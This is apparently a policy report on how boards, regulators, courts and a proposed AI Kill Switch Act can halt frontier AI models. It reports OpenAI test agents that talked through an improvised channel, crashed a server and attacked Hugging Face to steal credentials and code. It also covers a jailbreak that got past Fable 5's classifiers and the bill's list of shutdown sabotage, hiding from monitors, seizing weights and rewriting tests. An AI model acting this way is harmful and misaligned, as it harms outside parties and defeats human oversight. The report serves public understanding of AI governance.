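The evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Kolter's account shows that the committee can affect a launch date, but OpenAI has not said which models were involved, how long they were delayed or what worried the committee. A company may also accept a short delay much more readily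 than an indefinite one.

Unreleased OpenAI models posed the harder test that summer. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests had been exchanging messages through an improvised channel since May. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

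There were at least two obvious moments to stop those tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about either. After the harm had happened, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. A power centred on releases is limited because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Staff make the daily decisions about tests, and a committee of part-time directors with no known staff of its own is badly placed to supervise them.

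The committee also has little independence from the company. As of September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. The two directors who joined in July serve on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. When the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its safety chief cited the company's own standards.

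### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and its largest supplier undid a board decision that they had no legal right to reverse. At the time, the nonprofit's board controlled the whole company and investors had no vote. On November 17, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which it could do without anyone's permission. It said that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave few details.

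Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and ran the servers it depended on, but had no seat on the board. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The employees could expect to keep their work and much of their pay, but the board would have had hardly anyone left to run OpenAI's models. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

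The board had not tried to stop a product, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if directors shut down a model and published alarming test results. Some employees might well support them. But many staff were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion when the board acted, and a shutdown on safety grounds would threaten that kind of payout more directly than the dismissal did.

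Anthropic's staff have a formal way to achieve a similar result, if Mowshowitz is right that they can help the founders overrule the trust. Anthropic's suppliers also have money at stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment to Anthropic and offers to finance part of the cost, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock as the offering closed, and that Google bought about $10 billion. Microsoft's role in 2023 suggests that a supplier can put pressure on a board without holding votes. But suppliers can also compete with one another, so a trust opposed by one might find support from another.

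### The lesson of Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's has a longer record of conflict between a mission board and an owner. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, the deal set up an independent board to protect the brand's social mission and left Unilever in control of finances and operations. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to the local licensee, who kept the products on sale. The independent board sued, failed to get an early court order against the sale, and settled.

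The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter draw on this history in a 2026 paper about OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that they see the same tension at Anthropic, since both developers pair a body devoted to a mission with a company that must also serve investors. But they prefer Anthropic's version because a supermajority of its investors can terminate the arrangement.

There is a sensible case for such an exit. Trustees can be wrong, and if nobody can remove them, they may keep a harmless and useful system offline for years. Owners with no lawful way to end a dispute may also look for a way around it, as Unilever did. If the exit is written in advance, investors at least know what they are buying.

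Investors who can abolish the trust by supermajority vote are most tempted to do so when it is doing its job. They have no reason to abolish it for stopping an unprofitable model, which costs them little. But stopping the company's best-selling model could cost them hundreds of billions of dollars, and a supermajority that would never form over a small dispute might form within days. It might be better to guard against mistaken trustees by letting a court review their reasons, or by making a stop expire unless they renew it on new evidence.

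Unlike the Ben & Jerry's board, OpenAI's Foundation can also remove the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval to sell material assets. If OpenAI tried to copy Unilever by selling a halted model to a willing buyer, it would probably need the Foundation's consent. The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is therefore more useful as a warning about weak mission boards than as an argument for letting investors remove strong ones.

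Anthropic's listing also affects Fried and Reiter's argument, which they made before the founders received 50.1% of the general vote. If the override counts votes in the same way, outside investors can no longer end the trust without the founders' support. OpenAI's agreements could also change. The company reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner, and one person Fortune interviewed would not be surprised if it responded to investor objections by asking the attorneys general to modify the terms.

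### Whether either body could dissolve its company

Anthropic's trust could dissolve the company only together with the founders. Delaware requires a board resolution, which the trust's four directors could pass if all four seats were filled. The founders could then approve the dissolution with the 50.1% of stockholder votes carried by their Class F share, even if every other stockholder objected, unless Anthropic's charter gives another class a separate vote. Without the founders, the trust could not win stockholder approval, because the other stockholders together have too few votes. The founders could not start the process while the trust's directors opposed it.

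The OpenAI Foundation can stop OpenAI's models much more easily than it can dissolve the company. OpenAI's committee has no power to dissolve it. The Foundation could appoint directors willing to propose dissolution, but it owned only about 26% of the company after the 2025 reorganisation, so it would need other stockholders to agree unless its special shares carry a decisive vote on the question. Dissolution would also put at risk the Foundation's own stake, which is worth nearly $200 billion and which it needs to fund its grants.

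## Orders by regulators and courts to withdraw AI systems

A regulator or a court can stop an AI system even if the company's owners and managers all object. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department did this to Anthropic, which took its two newest models offline worldwide within five hours of receiving a letter. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

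### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. Both are built on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend their systems. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparation for a cyberattack. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

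That week, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that other developers' models worried him too. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios.

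On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. At 1 p.m., according to a company source, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and another model, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic left both running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and violations could bring criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models, by about 10 p.m. Its older models kept running.

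Lutnick intended a complete shutdown. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Export law gives the Commerce Department no general power to stop a US company from serving American customers. The order affected American customers only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners, so a developer that verified nationality might have kept much of its US business running. The shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

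### The evidence behind the order

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had seen a report it believed to be the basis of the order. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

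Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had unlocked routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifiers block only as a margin of safety, rather than any ability unique to Mythos.

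The company had an interest in that conclusion, but outside specialists largely agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking what any defender would ask. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter calling on the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

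The government has not published the evidence for its case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". A US official said the government had run its own tests. Another official said the government did not consider other models a national security threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

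This last argument partly answers Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. Anthropic measured what Amazon's technique had extracted from Fable 5, while officials worried about what else a gap in the safeguards of a more capable model might let through. That worry can be reasonable even if the first demonstration is harmless, but to support it officials would need some evidence that the technique also works on more dangerous tasks. Neither Amazon nor the government has made any public.

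Officials distrusted Anthropic before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive US systems, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

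Amazon was an awkward source for such evidence because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Claude to its own cloud customers through Bedrock. Nolan (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* that Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Estimates in June put Amazon's stake at $135 billion or more, so a lasting shutdown would have cost it a great deal. Amazon is therefore unlikely to have attacked Anthropic deliberately, but the report could still be wrong. An article in War on the Rocks argues that companies' unvalidated claims can decide public outcomes when no proper institution checks them. The same objection applies to accepting Anthropic's rebuttal without checking it.

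### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. The company wanted to show that it had already fixed the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, rejected its first changes as insufficient, according to the US official who spoke to Axios.

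The eventual fix was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Opus 4.8 answers the requests it blocks. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one did, so closing a gap that Anthropic considered minor made the product somewhat less useful to the public.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

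The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Lutnick publicly cited a new evaluation of the models' "diversion risks", the danger that they would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the more specific terms in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

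Anthropic also offered officials early access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. It did not need to offer any of this to block one technique. An agency that can switch off a company's best product at a few hours' notice can get concessions that no statute requires. Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners.

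### The dispute over the process

Anthropic said in a statement on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those conditions. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to withdraw a product, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing new models, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists all jailbreaks.

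Officials saw the order as a last resort. According to the Miami Herald, Sacks said they had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and "Dario refused". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or paused access. Some outsiders also blamed the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who argued that a firm that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it.

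Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". He confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said a letter of this kind did not need one. He added that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of models whose developers did not follow the voluntary testing scheme President Trump had set up on June 2.

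Some critics suspected that the export order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California has since ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, not a response to a credible threat. The ruling does not show that the export order had the same motive, but it does show why officials who can stop a company's products should have to give reasons that someone else can check.

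The best defence of how the government acted on June 12 is that it needed to move quickly. If officials believed that attackers could soon reach Mythos's full abilities, waiting for a hearing would have been reckless. The need for speed does not explain why they never published a standard in the weeks that followed. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the settlement, reached through private letters, left other developers unable to tell what had triggered the order or what had ended it. It also warns that companies may share less about their vulnerabilities if disclosing them can lead to a shutdown. Several members of Congress have since proposed bills to set clearer rules.

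### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, such letters usually concern specific buyers who may be involved in weapons programs, and the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Neither ground requires proof that anyone has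 misused the product. But the second concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

It is less clear whether someone who sends a prompt to a model and reads the reply has received an export, because the model's weights never leave the developer's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

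The department could reply that access to a model eventually gives away the technology. Through distillation, a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this would be enough, because programmers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the US as an export. Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible on its face, but thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. On June 18, members of Congress questioned what they called a "significant new application of export control authorities" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

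Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did on June 23. Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada who lost access. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The department lifted the controls a week later. Export control decisions are unusually hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary rules for judicial review. Challengers are mostly limited to arguing that the government exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, so in practice only the department could reverse its order quickly.

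### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides withdrawal powers between national market surveillance authorities, which deal with AI systems such as hiring tools or medical devices, and the European Commission, which deals through its AI Office with the general-purpose models that many systems are built on. The Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

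Under Article 79, a national authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply, the authority can ban the system from its national market. It must then tell the Commission and the other member states, which can object. Under Article 82, the authority can also order the withdrawal of a high-risk system that follows all the rules if an evaluation finds that it is still dangerous.

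Article 79 has limited reach for now because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, the power matters mainly for practices that the Act prohibits and for its transparency rules.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 93* says the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk across the EU, while for withdrawal the text requires only that the measure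 be "necessary and appropriate". It would be odd if the harsher measure needed less evidence, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the whole article as applying where the AI Office has identified noncompliance or serious systemic risk.

The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Before making a request, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. The European Commission describes informal technical dialogues as its "first tool of choice", and Wilson Sonsini expects it to use formal powers only if those dialogues fail (*EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). If Amazon had taken its report to the AI Office, the office would probably have begun by questioning Anthropic.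 Fable 5 might have stayed online for weeks, which would have been better for its users if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak and much worse if it was wrong. The Commission is not publicly known to have used Article 93 to withdraw or recall a model.

### Data protection bans

European data protection authorities stopped AI products well before the AI Act. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets them ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. The authority has to find a breach of data protection law, but does not have to show that the product is dangerous. A chatbot can hardly run without processing what its users type, so a processing ban effectively stops the service.

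Italy's data protection authority issued an urgent order against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, before finishing its inquiry. Ten days earlier, a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting it to train its models, and did not check users' ages.

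OpenAI blocked users in Italy the next day. In April the authority published a list of conditions, and on April 28 the service returned with clearer privacy notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and a step for users to confirm their age. OpenAI could estimate a user's country, though not their nationality, from their internet address, so it could shut off one country without affecting the rest of the world.

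The same authority could not hold a similar ban in place for as long today. OpenAI had no EU headquarters in early 2023, so each national authority could act alone. It has since made an Irish company responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator now takes the lead, and other authorities can issue urgent bans of no more than three months. A ban of this kind also works best against a company that wants to stay in the market. In January 2025, Italy asked the companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek how it used personal data. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Italy ordered a block on DeepSeek two days after its request.

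### Orders to delete models

In the US, the FTC can order a company to delete a model if the company built it through unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC can file a complaint if it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, but it must prove its case to win a contested order. Most deletion orders are settlements, in which the evidence was not tested at trial.

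A regulator can force a company to destroy its AI models because of how the company handled data, even without alleging that the models cause harm. The photo-app company Everalbum had to destroy its models in 2021 after the FTC alleged that it had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and had kept photos it had promised to delete. The FTC did not allege that the models were inaccurate or dangerous. It wanted to stop the company from profiting from data it should not have had.

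The order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023 was closer to a safety measure. The FTC alleged that the chain's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that its errors were more common in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using such technology for security and agreed to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. But the company had switched the system off in 2020, more than three years earlier, so the order came too late to protect the customers the system had misidentified.

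The FTC can act faster by asking a federal court for a preliminary injunction. The court weighs the agency's likelihood of success against the harm to each side and decides whether an injunction would serve the public interest. This remedy would suit a product that is still hurting people, but judges would probably hesitate to order a model deleted at so early a stage, since they could not undo it.

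### Driving permits

A permit reverses the usual burden, because the company needs permission to operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a driverless car company's permits without first going to court if it finds that the cars are not safe for the public or that the company misrepresented information about their safety.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The department said Cruise had at first shown it footage only up to the initial stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise's staff had relied on the video to show what happened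 and had not told regulators about the dragging.

Two days after the suspension, Cruise paused its driverless cars across the US, including in states where it still had permission to run them. Its chief executive resigned in November. The DMV had set no end date for the suspension, and Cruise never got its driverless permits back. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money it would take to expand in an increasingly competitive market. The suspension was also a cause, because Cruise had lost more than a year to its rivals. The company's lack of candour probably mattered as much as the crash, because a regulator that relies on a company's own reports has little other evidence once it stops believing them.

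### The blocks on Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week. Malaysia's regulator said it had already sent X two notices, and that the company had responded mainly by pointing to its system for user complaints.

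The images were public, so these regulators did not have to predict a risk or test a model. Laws on illegal online content let them order internet providers to cut off a service. Such a block does not require the developer's cooperation, but users can get around it with software that makes them appear to be in another country. In mid-January, X announced new restrictions on editing images of real people. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23, and Indonesia conditionally lifted its own on February 1.

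### How the cases compare

| Case | Evidence | Time until the stop | How long it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide (2026) | Amazon's report of a jailbreak, and unpublished government tests | 1 day after Amazon told the government | 14 days for some Mythos 5 users, 19 for Fable 5 | Returned with a new classifier |
| ChatGPT, Italy (2023) | A data leak and several alleged privacy breaches | 11 days after the leak | 4 weeks | Returned with new notices and an age step |
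| Cruise, California (2023) | An injury, and facts withheld from the regulator | 22 days after the crash | Never lifted | GM stopped funding the business |
| Everalbum, US (2021) | Alleged deception of users | 90 days allowed after the order | Permanent | Models destroyed |
| Grok, Malaysia and Indonesia (2026) | Abusive images in public view | Days after the images spread widely | 12 and 22 days | Returned after X added restrictions |

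The orders issued within days were all suspensions, and most ended within a month, after the company made a specific change. This is roughly how it should work, since a regulator acting that fast cannot know much. But a suspension can become permanent if the company cannot afford to wait. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, could wait 19 days, while Cruise depended on an owner that eventually stopped funding it.

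The order against Fable 5 is also the only one in the table that came before any known harm to users or the public. Regulators will have to act that early to prevent a catastrophe, but their evidence is easiest to dispute at that stage.

### Revoking a company's charter

All of these orders left the company in existence, but a state can also end a corporation that it created. Under section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the state's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a company's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its corporate powers. The court can then appoint receivers or trustees to wind up the company's affairs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, so this power could in principle be used against each of them.

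The court must judge the company's conduct rather than its technology. Delaware's courts have looked for a sustained pattern of fraud or lawbreaking, so one dangerous model would probably not be enough. The case would be stronger against a developer that repeatedly lied to regulators about its safety tests. Only the attorney general can bring the case, though an outsider with a proper interest can request it. The company could defend itself at trial and appeal, so the process might take years.

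Delaware has never used section 284 against an AI developer, and it has good reason to be cautious. Revoking a company's charter would put thousands of blameless employees out of work. Like any liquidation, it might also leave the model running under a new owner, unless the court ordered the weights deleted or restricted their sale. If a company is breaking the law with one product, an injunction against that product is faster and does less damage.

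### Private injunctions

People outside a company can also ask a court to stop an AI system, without waiting for a regulator. They need a legal claim of their own, such as copyright infringement or injury from a defective product. To get a preliminary injunction from a US federal court, they must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours them, and that the order would serve the public interest. A lawsuit based only on a general fear that a model might one day be dangerous would normally fail before the judge considered these questions, because the plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one.

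Another obstacle is that private plaintiffs, unlike the federal government, usually have to post security to cover the defendant's losses if an injunction turns out to be wrong. For a product earning billions of dollars, the security could be far more than a bereaved family or a small charity could pay. This requirement protects companies from mistaken injunctions, but it may also make it harder for the people most exposed to a harmful product to stop it.

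In December 2024, two Texas families asked a federal court to order Character.ai to take its chatbots offline until it fixed the alleged dangers to children. This was the closest thing to a full shutdown request. In January 2026, the company agreed to settle their lawsuit and those of other families, so no court decided whether the evidence justified taking the chatbots offline.

Copyright owners have had mixed results in court. In March 2025 a federal judge in California refused to stop Anthropic from training models on song lyrics while a lawsuit by music publishers continued, because the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. That November, a court in Munich ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics of nine German songs, at the request of the music rights society GEMA. The order was open to appeal and did not require OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT. US copyright law allows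 a court to order the destruction of infringing copies at the end of a case, and The New York Times has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models.

In the EU, approved consumer organisations can seek injunctions against breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers, without having to prove that any individual lost money or that the company was at fault. They must still convince a judge that the company is breaking the law. In May 2025, a German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, relying on privacy and competition rules. The court refused after a brief review, and Meta began the training a few days later.

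## Proposed government powers to shut down AI in an emergency

Congress has never passed a law designed to let an official shut down a frontier AI model in an emergency. The Commerce Department had to use export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026. Several bills would create that power, and the AI Kill Switch Act deals most directly with emergencies. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026.

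Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an AI agent built on its models was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The incident gave the sponsors an example, but the text Lieu published is dated July 13, before the disclosure, which may explain why the bill might not have applied to the incident. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that self-serving hype about the breach is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

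### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would have duties under the bill if it operates such a system, offers it to others through an API or a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

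The revenue test, read literally, leaves out new models. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the Commerce Department acted, so it had earned nothing the year before. A court might read the test more loosely and count revenue from all of a company's large models. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could also fix the problem, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. DHS would have to consider what the systems can do, how developers make the weights available and what compliance would cost small businesses. These updates would help the law keep up with the technology, but a future secretary could also use them to widen or narrow the law's scope without asking Congress.

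The bill does little about copies that a developer does not control. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that runs its own adapted copy of a licensed model. That firm would probably have no duties under the bill, because it does not earn $500 million by offering the system to others. The model's developer might have duties, but it could not control the firm's copy.

### What would allow an order

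DHS could issue an order only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Unintended conduct by the system kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

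Only the second of the four requires anyone to suffer harm, so Huxiu's objection that the switch would come too late does not apply to the other three.

The definition of loss of control is the broadest part of the bill. It applies when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without authorisation, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The list is not exhaustive, so the definition could also cover a coding agent that is asked to make a program pass its tests and rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program. Models have often behaved this way, and if such cases count, DHS could find an incident at almost any frontier developer.

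None of this applies to "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers provoke bad behaviour to find flaws. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began during such a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI could therefore have argued that DHS had no power to intervene.

DHS could have made two arguments that the bill's testing exemption did not apply. First, the bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. Second, the agent ran partly on OpenAI's GPT, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and OpenAI sells access to GPT models. Neither argument is certain to succeed, because the bill does not define "other structured testing". Congress could remove the doubt by ending the exemption as soon as a test affects anyone outside the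 company.

### The order and the appeal

The Secretary of Homeland Security would make the decision, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect civilian networks. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. Any order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It could suspend particular accounts, end all access, stop the model from producing outputs or shut the system down.

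A separate clause, on the technical abilities that companies must maintain, covers milder steps. When CISA writes rules on these abilities, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move dependent services to a backup or an older version. This clause refers to "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, whereas the secretary can give orders only once an incident has occurred. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes authority over a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which is broader than the bill's text provides.

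A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site. Because the weights are preserved, a mistaken order would be much easier to undo than an FTC deletion order. The secretary must also report to Congress on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

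The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force during that process. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. A company that used the full 48 hours could spend a week offline before its request was resolved. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

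The bill sets no standard of evidence for a shutdown order. A court would probably apply the usual test for agency decisions, which is whether the secretary acted arbitrarily or ignored important evidence. An order would last until the secretary lifted it or a court set it aside, so DHS could keep a model offline without showing that the danger continued.

### The fines

DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for lacking the required shutdown capability, and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. It would first have to give the company notice and a chance to be heard. The amount would depend on factors such as the gravity of the violation, the company's history and whether it reported the problem itself.

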